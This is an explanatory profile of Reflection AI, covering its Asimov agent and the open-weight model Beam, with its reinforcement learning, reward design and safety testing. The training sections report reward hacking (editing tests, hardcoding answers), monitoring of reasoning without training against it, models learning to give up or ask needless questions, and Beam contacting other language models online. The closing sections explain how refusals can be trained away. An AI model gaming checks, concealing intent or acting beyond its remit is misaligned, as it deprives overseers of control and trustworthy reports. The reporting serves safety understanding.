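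Training such an agent with RL requires tasks, an environment, an algorithm, and a way to check at scale whether the agent has succeeded. Laskin thought the last was perhaps the biggest challenge. Even in programming, code can pass its tests and still be wrong. Reflection's founding bet therefore depended on the reward-model problem, which Laskin had considered the hardest in his previous job. The problem is harder for this kind of agent because it acts through tools and its work may take many steps to judge.

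Kosner says the plan was at odds with where most of the industry was heading. Laskin described it more mildly in 2024, saying that groups inside the large laboratories were already working on depth, but as "side quests", and that he and Antonoglou thought they could move faster alone. Reflection's more unusual choice was to train models itself. It planned to run RL on open-weight models under its own control, while many new companies were building products on closed models they couldn't alter.

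### "Safety is reliability"

Laskin told Sequoia Capital in mid-2024 that something like a "digital AGI" (artificial general intelligence) was about three years away, or around mid-2027. He meant an agent with both breadth and depth that works on a computer, which excludes robots and physical work. One of his reasons was that AlphaGo had reached expert level within months when people in the field thought it would take decades. The other was that the largest models took months and billions of dollars to train, so researchers had run too few experiments to have found the best methods. The second reason seems stronger, because Go had a perfect reward and Laskin had just explained that most real work doesn't.

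He found the speed of progress "kind of alarming", and this led him to the subject of safety. He spoke warmly of interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, and mentioned a new paper on it from Anthropic. But his own definition was practical. He said that "to me, safety is reliability", meaning that a safe agent does what people intended and asked, without running around a computer breaking things. He called this perhaps a "utilitarian" kind of safety, so he seems to have known that it was narrow.

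The definition fits an agent that deletes the wrong files, a kind of danger most users of an agent in 2024 would have met long before any other. Reliability also matters for other kinds of safety, since a model that can't follow instructions consistently can't refuse consistently either. But the definition fails when the user means harm, because a more reliable agent is more dangerous if someone asks it to break into a hospital's computers.

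In Laskin's story about the chatbot that never answers, the developer wants the model to turn down some requests. In those cases the safe behaviour is to not do what the user asks, which is a counterexample to defining safety as reliability. Even if the definition is changed to mean reliability for the developer or for society, someone still has to decide whose intentions count, and reliability doesn't settle that. At Google, the people rating Gemini's answers judged safety as a separate criterion, alongside factuality and creativity, and safety had its own lead.

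Reward hacking is also a problem for the definition. People often fail to ask for exactly what they intend, and a policy can very reliably do what they asked at the expense of what they intended. Laskin and his co-authors had already warned about bad rewards in their 2020 paper on augmented data.

### Coding and Asimov

Reflection worked largely in private for its first year. On 7 March 2025 it announced $130 million in funding, according to SiliconANGLE's *Superintelligence startup Reflection AI launches with $130M in funding* (2025). Sequoia and CRV led a seed round of $25 million, and CRV and Lightspeed Venture Partners led a further $105 million. Nvidia's venture arm and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also invested, at a valuation of $555 million.

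The stated goal was now superintelligence, which Verdict reported as meaning a system that can do most tasks involving a computer. That definition is more modest than the usual one, a system far better than people at nearly everything, and is close to what Laskin had called digital AGI the year before.

The company started with coding. In its launch post, quoted in PYMNTS's *Reflection AI Raises $130 Million to Build Autonomous Coding Systems*, it said that solving autonomous coding "will enable superintelligence more broadly". Laskin has called coding the root-node problem for superintelligence, a phrase he once used for physics. An agent that writes software can use it to operate almost anything else on a computer. Code also comes with tests, which make success easy to check in part, even if Laskin was right that they can't check it completely. Laskin's speaker profile on Sessionize lists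 a 2025 talk on using RL to make open-weight models better at programming without supervision.

In *Partnering with Reflection*, Sequoia Capital promised agents that would do narrow, tedious jobs from start to finish, such as tidying old code or finding security holes. Reflection's first product, Asimov, instead answered engineers' questions about their company's software when it launched on 16 July 2025. Laskin told SiliconANGLE (2025) that the industry was in a "semi-autonomous phase", with agents "just starting to work".

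Reflection AI's *Introducing Asimov* explains the change of emphasis by saying that engineers working on large codebases spend up to 70 per cent of their time understanding and designing code and only about 10 per cent writing it. The company argued that an agent must understand a codebase extremely well to write code for it equally well. According to TBPN Digest's *Reflection AI's Misha Laskin on Asimov* (2025), Laskin complained that existing coding agents had "amnesia" and began each session knowing nothing about the code or the organisation.

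Asimov read code, design documents, GitHub discussions and chat history. Many small agents with long contexts searched these for material relevant to a question, then passed their findings to one larger reasoning agent with a short context, which wrote the answer. This division should lower costs, because the expensive model never has to read the whole codebase. Engineers could also tell Asimov to remember how something worked, which made a senior colleague's knowledge available to the team, and companies could control who edited these memories. The agents ran inside the customer's own cloud, so the code stayed there too.

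Reflection AI reported that, in blind tests, maintainers of large open-source projects preferred Asimov's answers to those of other coding products 60 to 80 per cent of the time. The Decoder gave figures from an internal survey, 82 per cent for Asimov and 63 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Code running on Sonnet 4. These add up to more than 100, so they can't come from one head-to-head comparison. Maintainers are good judges of answers about their own code, but all these figures come from the company selling Asimov, and they measure which answers people liked. Laskin's work on reward models is a reason to be careful with that measure.

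In the same month he called checking the reward the most fundamental bottleneck in AI and dismissed the pursuit of benchmark scores as an "ego play". He wanted to train agents on real work inside companies instead. To show how hard this gets, he gave the example of theoretical physics, where someone would have to build a realistic simulation of a physicist's daily work, with help from a very small number of experts, and find a way to pay for it.

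According to AI Engineer, the launch version of Asimov ran on other companies' models, so its results provide little evidence on Laskin's main idea, that Reflection's own RL could give a language model depth. In October 2025 the company raised $2 billion to train its own model from scratch.

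## The turn to open-weight models and the release of Beam, October 2025 to December 2026

Reflection had planned to run RL on open-weight models that other companies had pre-trained. By autumn 2025 the leading ones came from Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek, and many of the businesses Reflection wanted as customers couldn't use them. TBPN Digest (2025), summarising an interview with Laskin, lists legal exposure, doubts about the origin of the training data, and compliance risk as the reasons. So Reflection decided to pre-train its own model in the United States and publish the weights, and Laskin began to describe the company as the "American DeepSeek".

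This work was much more expensive. The October 2025 round raised $2 billion and valued Reflection at $8 billion, about 14 times its valuation in March. Nvidia put in about $800 million, according to the aggregator Particle News, and some of that was likely to return to Nvidia, which makes the chips Reflection trains on. The forecasting company FutureSearch reports a further round in March 2026 at a valuation of $25 billion, excluding the new money, and growth from roughly 60 staff to around 230. It also says Reflection pays roughly $150 million a month to rent computers at SpaceX's Colossus 2 site, on a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice. At that rate, the $2 billion would cover about 13 months of rent. Reflection has a separate $1 billion deal with the cloud company Nebius. It also has agreements with several US government agencies, according to *Reflection AI unveils its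 first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026).

### Owning a model or renting one

Laskin argues for open weights mainly on the grounds of ownership. "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open," he said in Constantin (2026), *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*. A business that uses a closed model is renting it from a provider that can raise the price, change the model or withdraw it, and the business's data usually passes through the provider's computers. A business that has the weights can run the model on its own machines, train it further on its own data, and keep using the version it has tested. The argument also applies to governments. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs*, presented Beam as an option for Western governments and companies that can't or won't use Chinese models.

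A developer could sell a customer a private copy of a model's weights, which would give the customer nearly everything Laskin means by ownership, so "by definition" is too strong. Publishing the weights also lets several companies host the same model and compete on price, and lets people who are not customers examine it. Reflection AI says on its research page that transformative technology flourishes when it is "accessible, forkable, and open to interrogation". Applied to safety, the idea is that outsiders can test an open model and study its internal workings without asking permission, while the developer of a closed model decides who gets that access.

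Particle News reported that in October 2025 Reflection intended to keep its data sets and full training pipelines private and to earn money from businesses and governments. It ended up releasing somewhat more than it had planned. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* that the release included the post-training recipes, and a long technical report describes how the company filtered its data. The data appears to have stayed closed. Researchers can therefore test Beam's behaviour and read how Reflection rewarded it, but they can't search the training text to check that the filters worked.

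### Four weeks of reinforcement learning

Reflection announced Beam on 5 October 2026 and released the weights on 16 October under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use with few conditions. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only about 23 billion for each token (a word or part of one), so it takes much less computation to run than its full size suggests. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and the model selects eight of them for each token.

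Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that pre-training covered 23.8 trillion tokens and took just under four weeks on 6,144 Nvidia chips. The main RL run took four weeks on about 10,500 chips of the same kind, using roughly 1.7 times as much chip time as pre-training. That is a large share of the training compute for RL, and it fits the bet Laskin and Antonoglou made when they founded the company.

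Laskin had said in 2024 that the hardest part would be checking at scale whether an agent had succeeded. Reflection mostly addressed this by choosing tasks that a program could check. It gathered several million tasks and kept nearly one million of the hardest and cleanest. For software tasks, agents took real changes from code repositories, rebuilt the program as it was before each change, and wrote tests that had to fail on the old code and pass on the new. Reflection used other checks to remove tasks whose instructions were too vague or whose tests a trivial solution could pass.

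During the run Beam attempted each task several times, and training reinforced the attempts that scored better than the others in their group. Half the attempts finished within about 12 minutes, but in roughly one training step out of five, at least one attempt had taken more than six hours. Reflection kept updating the model while slow attempts were still running, so one version of Beam might begin an attempt and a later version finish it.

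A model can pass tests by editing them or writing the expected answers into its code, so another model judged the final code of every software attempt that passed. If the judge found reward hacking, the attempt earned no more reward than a failure of the same length. The team kept updating the judge's instructions as Beam found new ways to cheat. They also monitored Beam's written reasoning for signs of an intention to cheat but did not train against those signs, probably because penalizing such reasoning may teach a model to hide it. Because the judge saw only the finished code, it could catch an altered test but would have had more trouble with a cheat that left no trace in the code.

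The most interesting result is that RL improved Beam's web browsing before the training included any browsing tasks. For about a quarter of the run Beam trained only on mathematics, science and competitive programming, and then for a while only on software engineering. Search and browsing tasks were added 83 per cent of the way through. Between the 27 per cent and 83 per cent marks, Beam's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, rose from 50.1 to 57.9. Laskin had expected pre-training to supply breadth and RL to supply depth, but here RL also added some breadth. The gain was modest, and Beam's pre-training had already included plenty of text about the web, so Beam was far from learning an unfamiliar skill from nothing.

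Pogorelec (2026), in *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests*, reports that when Beam had web access, it began to look for other language models and send them questions. She advises businesses to set up logging for this behaviour before they connect Beam to a network.

### Paying for every token

Reflection also trained Beam to use few tokens by reducing its reward slightly for each token it used. Antonoglou told Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, that if a team does this naively, the model "will just learn to not solve the task".

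Suppose, for example, that a correct solution earns 1 point, every 10,000 tokens deduct 0.2 points, and a serious attempt takes 10,000 tokens. A model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time earns 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 on average. If it gives up after 100 tokens it loses only 0.002, so training teaches it to give up. A serious attempt scores better than giving up only when the success rate is above about 20 per cent; at 50 per cent, it earns 0.3 on average. Comparing attempts within a group makes the problem worse, because when all of them fail, they differ only in length and the shortest gets the highest score.

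Antonoglou's remedy was a very large amount of RL, which eventually teaches a model to be both correct and brief. But more training can't help a model that has already learned to give up, so Reflection's removal of tasks that Beam nearly always failed probably mattered as much. Beam also has an effort setting that controls its token budget. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, a late checkpoint solved 35 per cent of the problems at high effort and the final one solved 41 per cent.

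The company says that Beam reasons about as well as GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with three to four times less computation. Its estimate is

computation ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens generated

The factor of 2 is there because each active parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. A 10,000-token answer from Beam therefore takes 2 × 23.4 billion × 10,000, or about 468 trillion, operations. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released the day before Beam's weights came out, has 42 billion active parameters and would take 840 trillion operations for an answer of the same length. If it could give an equivalent answer in 5,000 tokens, it would take only 420 trillion, but Meta hasn't published how many tokens it uses.

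As Pogorelec points out, the formula leaves out the work of reading the prompt, the computation for attention (the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones) and the overhead of running a service. These omissions matter most for agents, Beam's intended use, because an agent may read a whole codebase to write ten lines. The estimate also doesn't directly indicate price, and Reflection had not set one for its own service when the weights came out.

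Beam trails the strongest open models on raw scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, Pogorelec lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 90.6, Kimi K3 at 88.3, GLM-5.2 at 81.0 and Beam at 80.1. On a newer version of DeepSWE, Beam scored 44.4, close to GLM-5.2's 44.0 but nearly 30 points below DeepSeek's model. Antonoglou told Marshall that Beam compares favourably with V4.1 Flash on efficiency, but Reflection AI left DeepSeek out of its own chart of scores against tokens. Beam did better on LongBench-v2, a test of reasoning over long documents, scoring 67 per cent. Reflection AI places that result slightly behind Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max in one passage and ahead of it in another.

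The testing company Artificial Analysis said early signs pointed to Beam being one of the most token-efficient open models for its level of ability. FutureSearch reports that Beam ranked tenth among open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's overall index. Beam may not be the leading American open-weight model. Marshall reports that Meta claims that place for Muse Spark Open, though both models trail the best Chinese ones on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Reflection had set out to give Western customers an alternative to Chinese models, but they already had other alternatives when Beam came out, so its main attractions were its efficiency and permissive licence.

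### Training what a program can't check

No program can check whether an answer is helpful or safe. Reflection therefore trained a second copy of the model, the "alignment teacher", separately from the one that practised agent tasks. This copy learned partly from automatic checks and partly from judges and reward models, which Laskin had worked on at Google. Its training runs were shorter, and people checked them regularly.

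The teacher's principles are ranked, with safety and the model's identity as an AI assistant first. No instruction may override these two. Accuracy and following instructions come next, then helpfulness. This is a broader idea of safety than Laskin's "safety is reliability" from 2024.

To keep the reward model accurate, Reflection collected new human judgments every two weeks on answers from the latest version. Five people compared each pair of answers, and the three who agreed most set the label. Google had used a similar process for Gemini. Even so, after training on tasks that required it to ask a simulated customer for missing details, the model began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversation. This was a real but milder case of the problem in Laskin's story about a chatbot that learns to refuse everything. The team added two penalties, one for needless content and one for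 withholding an answer, and the problem shrank.

To train the model to admit when it didn't know an answer, a reward of 1 was given for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. If the model has a chance p of being right, answering gives an average reward of p, so it should answer only when p is above one half. An earlier five-level version also rewarded the right degree of confidence, but the model learned to exploit the way its confidence was judged from its wording. The simpler reward reduced a known weakness of long reasoning, in which questions that the model declines at low effort become wrong answers at high effort. This happened with 41 per cent of the declined questions before the training and 12 per cent afterwards.

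The team also tried to predict which habits RL would strengthen. Let π be the share of answers that show some habit, and g the amount by which the habit raises the reward, measured in standard deviations. If L is the logarithm of the odds of the habit appearing, then

dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

where κη is a constant that the team fitted on a single run. A habit that the reward favours spreads, and one that it penalises dies out. The speed depends on how common the habit already is. With the same g, a habit in half the answers has π(1 − π) = 0.25 and one in 1 per cent of them has about 0.01, so the odds of the rare one change 25 times more slowly. If the reward doesn't notice a habit at all, g is zero and the habit stays as common as it was before RL.

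A related formula predicted how much rewards would rise across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between forecast and result, against 0.46 for a simpler method. The team used the forecasts to remove habits such as needless formatting. Doing the same for dangerous behaviour would be valuable, but the forecasts start from a few dozen groups of answers, which would most likely not include behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers.

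Reflection then merged the two teachers by distillation, training one final model to imitate both. On the company's own safety tests, which include long conversations, agent tasks and attempts to trick the model, Beam refused or redirected 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and complied with 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. Moving from an alignment teacher with 100 billion parameters to one with 501 billion cut refusals of harmless requests by 48.7 per cent. Two outside firms also tested the model. Gray Swan tested it for resistance to attacks and for reward hacking, and Irregular tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

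### Weights that nobody can recall

These percentages describe Beam as Reflection released it. Anyone who downloads the weights can train them further on examples of compliance until the refusals disappear, which takes far less data and computing power than training a model from scratch. The provider of a closed model can watch for misuse, cut off a user, or fix a fault for everyone at once. Reflection can publish a better version of Beam, but it can't recall copies people have already downloaded. This also weakens the argument from inspection, because a dangerous flaw that an outsider finds in an open model is present in every copy, including those whose owners want to keep it.

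Reflection AI filtered harmful content out of Beam's pre-training data. That protection is harder to remove than trained refusals, because an attacker would have to teach the model the missing material. But Beam can process up to a million tokens at once, so an attacker who already has the missing documents could include them in the prompt.

Laskin does not seem to have answered this objection in public, but his company's risk ratings partly address it. Reflection rated Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks, meaning that it adds no material threat relative to comparable open-weight models. The argument is fairly good in Beam's case, because a criminal who wants an open model for hacking can already download Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which are both better at command-line work.

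The argument gets weaker as Reflection gets closer to its goals. If every developer compares its model only with the open models already available, each release may add only a little risk while the total still grows a great deal. Reflection also wants to build superintelligence and make it accessible to everyone. The developer of a model well ahead of all other open ones would have nothing comparable to measure it against, and would have to show that the release was safe on its own, even after someone had removed the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Selling private copies would keep most of the benefits Laskin attributes to ownership with less risk, but the public could not inspect the model, and a copy could still leak.
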